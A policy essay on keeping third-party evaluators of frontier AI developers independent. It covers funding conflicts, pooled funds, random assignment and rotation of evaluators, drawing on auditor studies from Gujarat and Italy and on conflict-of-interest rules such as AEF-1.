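Accenture and Anthropic also sell products together. Under a December 2025 deal, their joint business group was to train about 30,000 people, and tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Anthropic said at the time that the companies also planned products for banks, hospitals and government. Accenture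 now advertises a cybersecurity platform that the two launched together.

Little of this would count as a fee from Anthropic, even though a harsh report could endanger it. When Accenture's developers use Claude, Accenture pays Anthropic, and when the two companies win a customer together, the customer pays. TechInformed reported that Accenture had also announced a partnership with OpenAI eight days before the Anthropic deal. If Accenture later evaluates OpenAI, it will have the same conflict of interest.

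Accenture's size does offer some protection. It has about 9,000 clients, many of which might reconsider using the firm if they learned it had hidden a danger in a product it recommended to them. By DeAngelo's reasoning that is a great deal of collateral, but Arthur Andersen also had a great deal, and it didn't prevent that firm's audit failures.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". One of its minimum conditions was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture seems to fail this condition, unless "significant" is measured against its $70 billion in revenue. A rule against other business would catch what the fee threshold misses, and it wouldn't require an evaluator to have many clients. But it would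 exclude most big consulting firms, which may be the only organizations able to supply large numbers of evaluators quickly.

### How a pooled fund would work

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays its evaluator directly because neither pooled nor government funding exists yet. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the most concrete plan for pooled funding in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They model it on the TÜV, the German inspection organizations that grew out of an association founded after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865.

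The leading AI companies would provide most of the money, and philanthropists would add to it. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, about what a large US company pays its financial auditor. Anthropic's pledge a year later averaged $200 million a year, which suggests that the companies could afford much more.

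Setting contributions by formula is better than asking for voluntary gifts. If Anthropic gave $200 million and two rivals gave $50 million each, Anthropic would supply two-thirds of the pool and have the most influence. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the formula. A company that builds its own data centres records the cost as capital spending, while one that rents computing power may record much of it as a running cost and owe far less. A charge on all computing costs, whether the equipment is owned or rented, would be fairer, though somebody would have to check the companies' figures.

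Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. The Forum could start the fund quickly because it already supports the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, initially managed. But this would also give the Forum's member companies a large say in the new fund's first rules, including who qualifies as an evaluator.

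The fund would select the evaluators as well as pay them. This is the most valuable part of the plan, because a company that chooses its own evaluator can favour a lenient one even when the money comes from elsewhere. To qualify, evaluators would need good security and a record of testing models. Requiring that record gives developers some influence over selection, because until now an organization could build much of it only if a developer gave it access.

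Koivula and Tlaie also say that evaluators need sufficient access, a protected way to report interference, and sanctions against companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund would struggle to impose such sanctions, because its harshest penalty would be to expel a company, which would then no longer have to contribute.

#### If three companies supply most of the pool

More than 20 businessmen founded the boiler association, but a frontier AI fund might start with only three companies, so it would lose a larger share of its budget if one left. Suppose three developers pay $30 million each and philanthropists add $10 million. If one developer leaves after a harsh report, the fund shrinks from $100 million to $70 million. If 20 companies had each paid $5 million instead, losing one would leave $95 million.

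An evaluator that works directly for three developers in equal shares loses a third of its income if one of them drops it. An evaluator paid from the three-company pool loses 30% if one developer leaves and the fund spreads the cut evenly, which is hardly better. But the pool makes the loss less likely, because a developer that wanted to punish one evaluator would have to leave the whole fund, probably in public, and cut funding for evaluators it likes as well.

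Evaluators who had nothing to do with the harsh report would also lose income, so they might urge their colleagues to be careful. The fund's managers might steer work away from an evaluator that upset a major contributor. Pooling also doesn't counter interests that all the contributors share. If three companies finance the fund and all prefer shorter tests, no contributor would argue for longer ones.

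Contributors could reduce this pressure by paying several years in advance, so that leaving would not immediately hurt the fund. A compulsory charge would be stronger, because a company that disliked a finding couldn't leave the scheme. Regulators in other industries already collect such fees from the companies they supervise. Direct evidence on central payment is limited. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat paid pollution auditors from a central fund, but it changed several other things at the same time, so it can't show what the payment alone achieved.

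Nonprofits that refuse developers' money would also have to decide whether to refuse money that developers have pooled. If METR declined to take part, the fund would have to operate without the best-known evaluator.

### METR and its donors

METR has raised roughly $71 million in commitments without developers' money, which shows how far donations can replace fees. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

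METR's rules used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an undated forum post that the organization was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was then open to donations from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses any donation made by developers' employees or at their direction. AVERI accepts money from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage sees these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but employees often own shares in the company, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a donor is worried about the company or loyal to it.

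Donations can be as concentrated as fees. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received $22.7 million from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Donations can also vary sharply from year to year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack essay, describes a tax filing in which Redwood Research's revenue fell almost to zero from one year to the next. The filing may overstate the trouble, because US nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. The accountants' threshold covers only the clients that a firm audits, so an evaluator could take 15% of its income from each of three developers and the other 55% from a single donor without breaking it.

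#### The criticism of METR's funding

David Sacks attacked METR's links with Anthropic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) goes further and criticises most of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that includes METR. Bak-Coleman says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities support the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organization, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, for the philanthropic adviser Longview, and for two research groups that Bak-Coleman says received money from the same donors.

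Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity linked to them paid for environmental inspectors. He doubts that putting a nonprofit between the companies and the inspectors would remove the influence, or that the public would believe it had. He also criticizes METR using its own conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff are asked whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

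In a viral post, the Substack author Kevin Bass made a more specific accusation. He claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund METR through two philanthropic organizations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos repeated the claim without checking it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Moskovitz says that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR names neither organization among its supporters, but it says it has many others it doesn't name, and it receives money from pooled funds that have their own donors.

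METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It also says on its website that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it discloses in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove. METR's response addresses the charge that developers pay it, but not the charge about investors, who may gain from a developer's success without working for the company.

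Bak-Coleman makes a stronger case that the funding looks bad than that it influences METR's findings. He maps relationships but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding. He also says that he relied heavily on AI to build the map, and he asks readers to report errors. A donor's investment could soften a report only if METR badly needed that donor's money and expected to lose it over bad news about the company. The oil comparison is also loose, because some of these donors give to METR out of fear of what AI companies might do. But a donor can have both that fear and a valuable stake, and readers can't know which would matter more.

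More disclosure would help. METR's funding page names donors without amounts, whereas Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with its date and size. If METR did the same, outsiders could check which donors exceed the accountants' 15% threshold, about $10.7 million out of $71 million, and concentrate on the few large donors that METR would struggle to replace.

### Access after the money changes

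Funding reform can remove the threat that a developer will withhold payment, but it doesn't give evaluators a right to access. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it, while it would pay METR nothing for the pilot they discussed, yet in both cases Anthropic decides whether the evaluators get access. New money also wouldn't quickly produce more evaluators, as METR's hiring difficulties show.

A well-designed fund could still do more than replace fees. In the earlier example, an evaluator without fees had 3.5 at stake in access and faced an expected loss of 3 from exposure, so it was still tempted to soften its findings. If the chance of exposure was 10%, the loss from being exposed would be 30, and raising that loss above 35 would remove the temptation. A fund that controlled much of the industry's work might do this by refusing further work to any evaluator it caught softening a report. The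 threat would not deter an evaluator that doesn't take the fund's money, and it would not correct unconscious bias.

The fund could also require each member company to agree in advance to admit whichever qualified evaluator the fund sent and to give it a minimum amount of time and information. A developer could then no longer punish a harsh report by inviting a different evaluator next time. This would be a much bigger concession than 0.05% of capital spending, and companies might well refuse unless a law required it.

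## Assigning and rotating evaluators when few are qualified

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one and drop it later if it turns out to be strict. Under assignment, an outside body matches evaluators with developers, usually by lottery. Rotation limits how long any evaluator stays. In the earlier condition, assignment lowers p, the added chance that an adverse finding ends the relationship, and rotation lowers V, because a relationship that has to end soon is worth less. Studies from India and Italy suggest that assignment can make auditors much stricter, but both places had more auditors than frontier AI has evaluators.

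### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around two large cities. A lottery put 233 into the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules.

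Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. A central pool that the researchers had raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "back-checks". The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

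Under the old system, the reports were close to worthless. Auditors hired by the factories reported 93% of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, most of them just under it, while back-checks at the same factories found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

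The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. That is encouraging for AI evaluation, where better evaluators may not exist. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39% of their particle readings just below the limit when back-checks found only 14% there.

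The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because water pollution fell. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It rarely did so when a factory was slightly over. Honest AI evaluations might change developers' behaviour less, since a bad result seldom carries a legal penalty.

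Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would have worked without the others. With central payment alone, for example, factories could still have sought out a lenient auditor. Only the accuracy bonus has separate evidence. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when the bonus began, but every auditor in that system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

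The pool of auditors was small, but more volunteered than the researchers needed. In the first year, 18 of the 42 active audit firms took assigned factories, and in the second year, 27 of 34 did. The 18 first-year firms averaged about 13 assigned factories each, so none of them depended on a single factory.

Back-checks may carry over to a market with few evaluators better than the lottery does, because they need only one competent checker with no stake in the result. The engineering colleges belonged to a separate class of auditor that could not audit these factories, so they had no customers there to protect. In the earlier example, an evaluator with both fees and access at stake had 5 to lose from an adverse finding, against an expected loss from exposure of 3 (a 10% chance of losing 30). Adding a 20% chance of a back-check that always caught a softened finding would raise the chance of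 exposure to 28% and the expected loss to 8.4. If the back-check caught only half of softened findings, the expected loss would be 5.7, still more than the 5 the evaluator would lose from an adverse finding.

However, an AI evaluation is much harder to repeat than a pollution reading. A second organization would need the same model and the same access, and two careful teams could still disagree about whether a model had tried to deceive them. Repeating the tests in a report also wouldn't reveal which tests the evaluator had avoided.

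### Town auditors in Italy

Italy made a similar change on a much larger scale. Every municipality needs a professional accountant, or a board of three in larger towns, to audit its budget and advise on it. Mayors used to effectively choose these auditors, but in 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced their choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ran out, between 2012 and 2015. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) used this timing to compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched, in a sample of 5,603 towns.

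The draw broke many personal ties. After the reform, the share of auditors who served a second term fell from 57% to 1%, the share who lived in the town they audited fell from about 31% to 1%, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%.

Towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments both rose by about 8%. The towns raised over 20% more from the local property tax, apparently by taxing buildings that had previously escaped it, and didn't cut spending. The effects were larger where the old auditors were more likely to have been under the mayor's influence, for example where one of them was a local resident.

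This is better evidence for assignment itself than the Gujarat experiment, because the reform left auditors' duties and pay rules alone and added no back-checks. But the reform also brought in people who had never audited a town before, and most of the improvement in small towns came from them. They can't be the whole explanation, because finances also improved in larger towns, which could receive only auditors with previous municipal experience.

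The Italian lottery drew from a list of about 22,000 accountants, 60% of them new to the work, and covered 6,627 municipalities. Officials drew three names for every vacancy in case somebody refused. Around 20% of those drawn first refused, but fewer than 3% of towns needed another draw. Vannutelli concludes that mandatory rotation can limit conflicts of interest if combined with random assignment and a large pool of candidates. Frontier AI evaluators could also be assigned by lottery, but there is currently no large pool of them to draw from.

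According to a later summary of the study, the benefits grew with the auditor's expertise. Vannutelli takes this as a sign of a possible trade-off between bias and information. The reform remained unpopular with the people it constrained, and in December 2019 large municipalities won back the power to choose the heads of their audit boards.

### A lottery with few names

Suppose k evaluators can test for a particular danger and one of them is lenient. A developer that knows which one is lenient and can choose its evaluator will pick that one every time. If a lottery with equal chances assigns the evaluator instead, the developer gets the lenient one with probability 1/k, and each evaluator tests the same developer about once every k rounds.

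| Eligible evaluators | Chance of the lenient one in a given round | Chance of getting it at least once in three rounds | Average gap between meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 round |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 2 rounds |
| 3 | 33% | 70% | 3 rounds |
| 5 | 20% | 49% | 5 rounds |
| 18 | 6% | 16% | 18 rounds |

The last row uses the number of firms that took assigned factories in Gujarat's first year. With two evaluators, a developer that has four models a year tested would work with each evaluator about every six months. The evaluators would get to know the developer's staff well and have plenty of reason to stay on good terms with them.

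k can be small even when the list of evaluators is long, because evaluators specialise. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology and Apollo Research looks for scheming, and neither could easily take the other's place. Ten evaluators spread evenly over five dangers leave two for each. Refusals and conflicts of interest reduce the number further. If each of two specialists is unavailable 20% of the time, as in the Italian draw, both are available in only 64% of rounds. In the other 36%, at most one is available, so there is no choice to make by lot.

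Adding generalists would increase k but could make the evaluations worse. Suppose a pool has one honest specialist, who has an 80% chance of discovering a certain danger, and one lenient specialist, who never reports it. A lottery between them gives a 40% chance that the danger is reported. Adding eight honest generalists, each with a 30% chance of discovering the danger, cuts the chance of drawing the lenient evaluator from 50% to 10%, but it also cuts the chance that the danger is reported to 32%. In this invented example, the larger pool is better only if each generalist is more than half as likely as the honest specialist to discover the danger. A big consulting firm's willingness to join the pool therefore wouldn't be enough to show that adding it would improve the evaluations.

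Assignment has some value even when k is 1, because the developer can't turn away the only evaluator. In the earlier example, guaranteed access reduced p from 0.5 to 0.2, which was enough to remove the temptation to soften a finding, regardless of the number of evaluators. But this result depends on the guarantee, which came from a government in both Gujarat and Italy. A developer that had only volunteered for assignment could leave if it disliked the evaluator it was assigned, or admit the evaluator and then give it too little time.

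### The proposal to assign credit ratings

The United States considered assignment for credit ratings, a market much closer to frontier AI in its concentration. Banks and other issuers of structured finance products (securities built from pools of loans) choose and pay the agencies that rate those products. In 2010 the Senate backed a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker for an independent board to choose the agencies instead. Congress later weakened the proposal and told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first (Carrier Management, 2013). The SEC then had to adopt an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

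SEC staff wrote the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and the Commission expressed no view on its findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the report examined three options: assigning rating agencies, changing an existing SEC programme on ratings, and paying agencies in some other way. The report recommended none of them, only a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss them, which the SEC held in May 2013. Eight years later, the Structured Finance Association (2021), an industry body, was still advising against assignment, which others had proposed.

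The staff had noticed that an issuer unhappy with its assigned rating could undermine the plan by buying a second one from an agency of its choice and publishing both. An AI developer could likewise commission a friendlier evaluation and publish it alongside the assigned one. Some agencies might also have declined to take part, and an assignment system with few qualified evaluators could not work if many refused.

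A lottery would also have had trouble with capacity. In March 2024 there were ten registered rating agencies, and the three largest earned 91% of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). An equal draw would send 70% of the work to the seven smaller agencies, which could hardly absorb it at first. A draw weighted by size would avoid that problem but would mostly select the same three agencies. Gujarat weighted its draw by the number of certified teams at each firm, which worked because there were plenty of firms. In AI evaluation, weighting by capacity would favour organizations that are already large, and developers helped determine which ones grew through their past decisions about access.

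The Structured Finance Association argued that assignment would replace one conflict of interest with another and give too much power to a small board. Its members include issuers with an interest in making that choice themselves, but the objection gets stronger as the pool of evaluators shrinks. A true lottery leaves the board no discretion over who gets a particular job, but the board still decides who is eligible. If only two evaluators are candidates, excluding one determines who gets the job. Developers would then have good reason to lobby the board over qualifications, perhaps by asking for security standards that only one evaluator could meet.

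### How many teams rotation needs

Rotation can work without a lottery, but only if enough teams are available to take over. Suppose a team evaluates one developer for T years and must then wait Q years before evaluating a rival. The wait protects trade secrets, which is also why developers have discussed barring evaluators from working at rivals simultaneously. Each team works T years out of every T + Q, so covering m developers continuously requires at least m(T + Q)/T teams.

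With two-year terms and a one-year wait between them, five developers need 5 × 3/2 = 7.5 teams per domain, which rounds up to eight. Four domains would need 32 teams, unless some teams could cover more than one domain. Eight teams per domain are enough only if the developers change teams at different times. If all five changed on the same day, the five departing teams would be waiting while five new ones started, so each domain would need ten.

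If each team has six people, eight teams would employ 48, about as many as METR employs full-time. Three of those teams would always be waiting or in reserve. They could develop new tests or study open-weight models, but someone would have to pay them. Without the waiting period, five teams could swap assignments, so the other three are needed only to protect the developers' secrets. It seems reasonable to ask the developers to pay for them.

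Longer terms reduce the number of teams needed and the time lost to learning. The next table assumes five developers, a one-year wait and six months for a new team to learn a developer's systems.

| Length of term | Teams needed in each domain | Share of the term spent learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 50% |
| 2 years | 8 | 25% |
| 3 years | 7 | 17% |
| 5 years | 6 | 10% |

Lengthening terms from one year to three reduces the number of teams needed by three and avoids most of the lost time. Extending them to five years saves only one more team and gives evaluators and developers two more years to grow close. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that terms longer than a year may be better when an auditor must spend heavily to learn a client's business.

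### Lost knowledge against weaker ties

Rotating evaluators probably does more harm through lost knowledge than through higher fees. In the invented figures used earlier, an audit cost $120,000 in the first year and $100,000 in each later year. The average is then $104,000 a year over a five-year term and $110,000 over a two-year term, a difference of about 6%. Missing a danger could do far more harm, and a new team may miss one because it doesn't know which internal records are unreliable, which employees answer candidly or what the previous team requested and never received. The developer still knows all of this. A handover file would help if the developer couldn't edit it. Some of the previous team's knowledge would soon lose its value anyway, since developers replace their models several times within a two-year term.

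In return, a new team has no past approvals to defend, so it avoids the pattern of growing concessions that Moore and colleagues described. It may also find what its predecessor left out, which raises q, the chance of exposure. This works less well with only two evaluators, because each knows the other will soon examine its work. They might compete to find each other's mistakes or quietly agree not to look for them.

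Results from Italy suggest that the hope of reappointment affects auditors. Under the old system, auditors could serve at most two terms. The reform improved finances more in towns where the last auditor they chose was in a first term than in towns where that auditor was in a second. Vannutelli reads this as a sign that second-term auditors, who could not be reappointed, had been less lenient. She doesn't observe leniency directly, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it supports a fixed term that the developer can neither renew nor cut short.

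Rotation without assignment looks much weaker. Gujarat's old rules already barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and capped each team at 15 factories a year. Auditors still falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. A factory that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one, so auditors could still win business by being lenient. Nobody measured what the reports would have looked like without the three-year limit, so it may have done some good, but it didn't prevent frequent false reports.

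American company auditing is less informative. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation around the time of the 2002 reforms, but that it was not adopted. Vannutelli writes that the United States did introduce mandatory rotation of audit firms after the Enron scandal, and that concentration among auditors limited its effect. These accounts can't both be right, so her remark is weak support for any claim about how firm rotation performs in a concentrated market. The concern about concentration is still sensible, because a company that has to leave one of a few large firms can only go to another of them.

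Having only a few evaluators might also help. Duflo and colleagues point out that a few prominent auditors may guard their reputations more carefully than many obscure ones, even when clients hire them. They add that, judging by recent American history, this isn't enough without a regulator.

### Rotating people instead of organizations

An evaluator could keep working with the same developer but rotate the people who do the work, which avoids the need for eight organizations in each domain. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator with five developers, two-year terms and a one-year wait would need eight people qualified to lead an evaluation. That is still difficult for a small nonprofit, but much easier than founding seven more organizations.

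Changing people in stages would preserve more knowledge. If half of a team leaves each year, nobody stays longer than two years and half of the team always has at least a year's experience with the developer. Newcomers can learn about the developer's systems from colleagues instead of relying on the developer to explain them. This would especially suit embedded evaluators, because they have the most opportunity to become friends with the developer's staff.

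The Italian results can't show whether this would be enough. Italy's municipal auditors are self-employed, so rotation changed both the person and the business, and the two effects can't be separated. In AI evaluation, rotating team leaders would change only the person. A new team leader would have no friendships at the developer and no earlier judgments to protect, but would still work for an organization that wants to be invited back. If METR moved its staff between OpenAI and Anthropic every two years, it would need access to both companies as much as before.

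## Conflict-of-interest rules in a small pool of experts

Lotteries and rotation draw on a list of eligible evaluators, and conflict-of-interest rules shorten that list. In most professions this causes little difficulty, because a client can replace an excluded expert with another. Replacements are harder to find in frontier AI, where many experts used to work for a developer that probably paid them partly in shares.

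### What the usual rules are meant to stop

A ban on equity deals with an incentive that doesn't depend on how the developer reacts. If an evaluator owns shares in a developer, a bad report can cost it money even if the developer takes the criticism well. The earlier condition for softening a finding then needs another term:

p × V + L > q × R

L is the value the evaluator's shares would probably lose after an adverse finding. In the earlier example, guaranteed access cut p × V to 2, below the expected loss from exposure of 3. If the shares would lose 1.5, the left side rises to 3.5, above 3, and the temptation returns. Changing who pays the evaluator wouldn't remove that temptation either.

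A ban on advisory work for the same client is meant to stop evaluators from evaluating their own work. An evaluator that helped design a developer's safeguards would be embarrassed to report that those safeguards fail. A ban on other business with the developer prevents it from threatening revenue unrelated to the evaluation, such as Accenture's revenue from joint sales with Anthropic.

Cooling-off periods keep people who recently left a company from evaluating it. They may feel loyal to old colleagues or have built the systems they would be testing.

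Limits on job offers are aimed at evaluators who hope to work for the developer later. US accounting law has a narrow version. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. This rule could backfire when there are few evaluators, because a developer could disqualify a strict one by hiring the person who led its work. Barring the individual from taking the job would be safer because the evaluator would remain eligible.

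### AEF-1 and the open letter

The main attempt to write such rules for AI evaluators is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that includes METR. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published the standard on December 4, 2025. An evaluator fills in a checklist for each evaluation, so readers can see which conditions the evaluator met.

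Section 2.2 requires that the developer under evaluation (the "system provider") did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Section 2.4(3) covers equity, including any stake that a competing developer holds in the evaluator. Under section 2.4(5), the evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

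Section 2.2 prohibits a kind of relationship, but section 2.4 only requires evaluators to disclose one. As worded, section 2.4 allows an evaluator to have a serious conflict if it describes the conflict clearly. This makes AEF-1 much easier to meet than a ban, which may help explain why METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early.

The open letter on embedded evaluators is stricter in places. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

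1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and both disclose and mitigate conflicts. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Developers should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, subject to limited and temporary redactions.
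4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as a developer's own highly privileged employees.

The first condition applies to ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, so it also covers control by a rival, which section 2.2 of AEF-1 leaves out. But it applies only to organizations. It doesn't require individual evaluators to sell their shares, and it sets no cooling-off period for people who have just left a developer.

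The signatories, who numbered more than 200 by the time Transluce updated its page, include the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and FAR.AI. They signed in a personal capacity, but their organizations would gain if developers followed the rule against other business, because it would exclude many of the big consulting firms that might compete with them. The rule may still be a good one, but this conflict shows how hard it is to find people who understand evaluation and have no stake in the rules. NPR identifies the Forum's chair as Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

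### How well the criticisms of AEF-1 hold up

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares AEF-1 with conflict policies in medicine and science and finds it full of loopholes. He notes that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the policy many medical journals follow is about one. He also complains that its 39 references are nearly all about AI and leave out decades of research on conflicts of interest.

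Bak-Coleman's objection about recent employment is correct on this specific question. Section 2.4(5) contains the word "simultaneously", so an evaluator who left a developer last month can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, was a listed contributor to the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in 2024, so the *PNAS* rule would have required the researcher to disclose the work. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job.

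The same question, about simultaneous employment, does not cover pending job offers. METR answered no to it when assessing Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, although one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Anthropic was then preparing for what could be the largest stock-market listing ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so a job there might have come with valuable shares.

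However, Bak-Coleman's evidence for those talks is a link to the disclosures in METR's own report. METR apparently told readers about the conflict even though the specific question didn't require it. Section 2.4's general wording seems broad enough to cover both job talks and recent employment, since either could be a "potential conflict". But evaluators have to decide for themselves what counts, and they decided differently in these cases. A question covering the past four years and any current job talks would fix most of this with very little effort. Even with disclosure, the evaluator who was in job talks stayed on the project, which a stricter policy would probably not have allowed.

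AEF-1 covers direct shareholdings of a spouse, partner or dependant. To show what it misses, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organization with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the AI company, and the sister, who still works there, offers her brother a job during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman correctly says that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this, although an honest evaluator would surely recognise several of these ties as potential conflicts under the general clause. The specific questions could easily be extended to siblings and parents, but extending them to friends would be much harder because nearly everyone in such a small field would have something to report.

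His point about donors is stronger. Section 2.2 concerns control by the developer, so an evaluator could meet the condition while depending heavily on a philanthropist who owns shares in the developer. The general disclosure clause may not help, because the evaluator might not know what its donors own. A standard could require evaluators to ask their largest donors about their holdings and publish the answers or refusals.

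Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address how developers could use future access to influence current evaluations. This is true, but it would be true of any checklist, because disclosing that an evaluator needs access to the next model doesn't remove the need. The open letter's condition on retaliation comes closer to addressing the problem, but the protections it names are against lawsuits and lost funding, so they wouldn't apply if a developer simply didn't invite an evaluator back.

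Bak-Coleman also objects that Section 2.2 would not stop a developer from controlling an evaluator of its competitors, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges. But the objection matters more in AI than in most industries because there are so few developers that an investment by any of them creates a possible conflict in nearly every evaluation the organization could do.

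The only response Bak-Coleman describes so far came after his first essay, when people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. That response answers the charge that the Forum had no conflict-of-interest rules, but not his later criticisms of the rules' content.

### Equity among the experts

Excluding anyone who owns shares in a developer or has recently worked for one would be the simplest way to close these gaps, but it could rule out too many of the people who know how developers train and test their models. Evaluators already struggle to hire, and a candidate who must first give up shares has one more reason to stay at the developer.

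Former employees of AI developers often can't sell their shares, because private companies usually restrict sales. This problem should ease as developers go public. Once a company's shares are publicly traded and any post-listing restrictions have ended, an evaluator could require new staff to sell within a few months. Until then, a rule requiring immediate sale in practice prevents evaluators from hiring many former employees.

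Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards less strict than excluding everyone with a tie to industry. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving in either direction between industry and auditing would observe a cooling-off period. They would also standardise the terms of engagement so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. An organization that lacks the necessary expertise could subcontract or join a consortium. A consortium could also help with conflicts, since one member might have a qualified person who holds no shares in the developer even if another member has none.

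A cooling-off period keeps experts out of far fewer evaluations if it applies only to their former employer. With five developers of equal size, someone who has just left OpenAI could still work on the other four, or 80% of the possible evaluations. That would address loyalty and people checking their own work, but not conflicts from owning shares. A former OpenAI employee who owns OpenAI stock might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic as well as from a gentle one on OpenAI, so shares in one developer can create a conflict in evaluations of all of them.

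Medicine has a useful compromise. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. A tie counts as relevant even when the company only makes a competing product. An AI evaluator could similarly let a staff member who owns shares in a developer explain its systems and suggest tests, while colleagues without shares draw the conclusions. The shareholder would still influence those colleagues, especially if nobody else understood the system as well.

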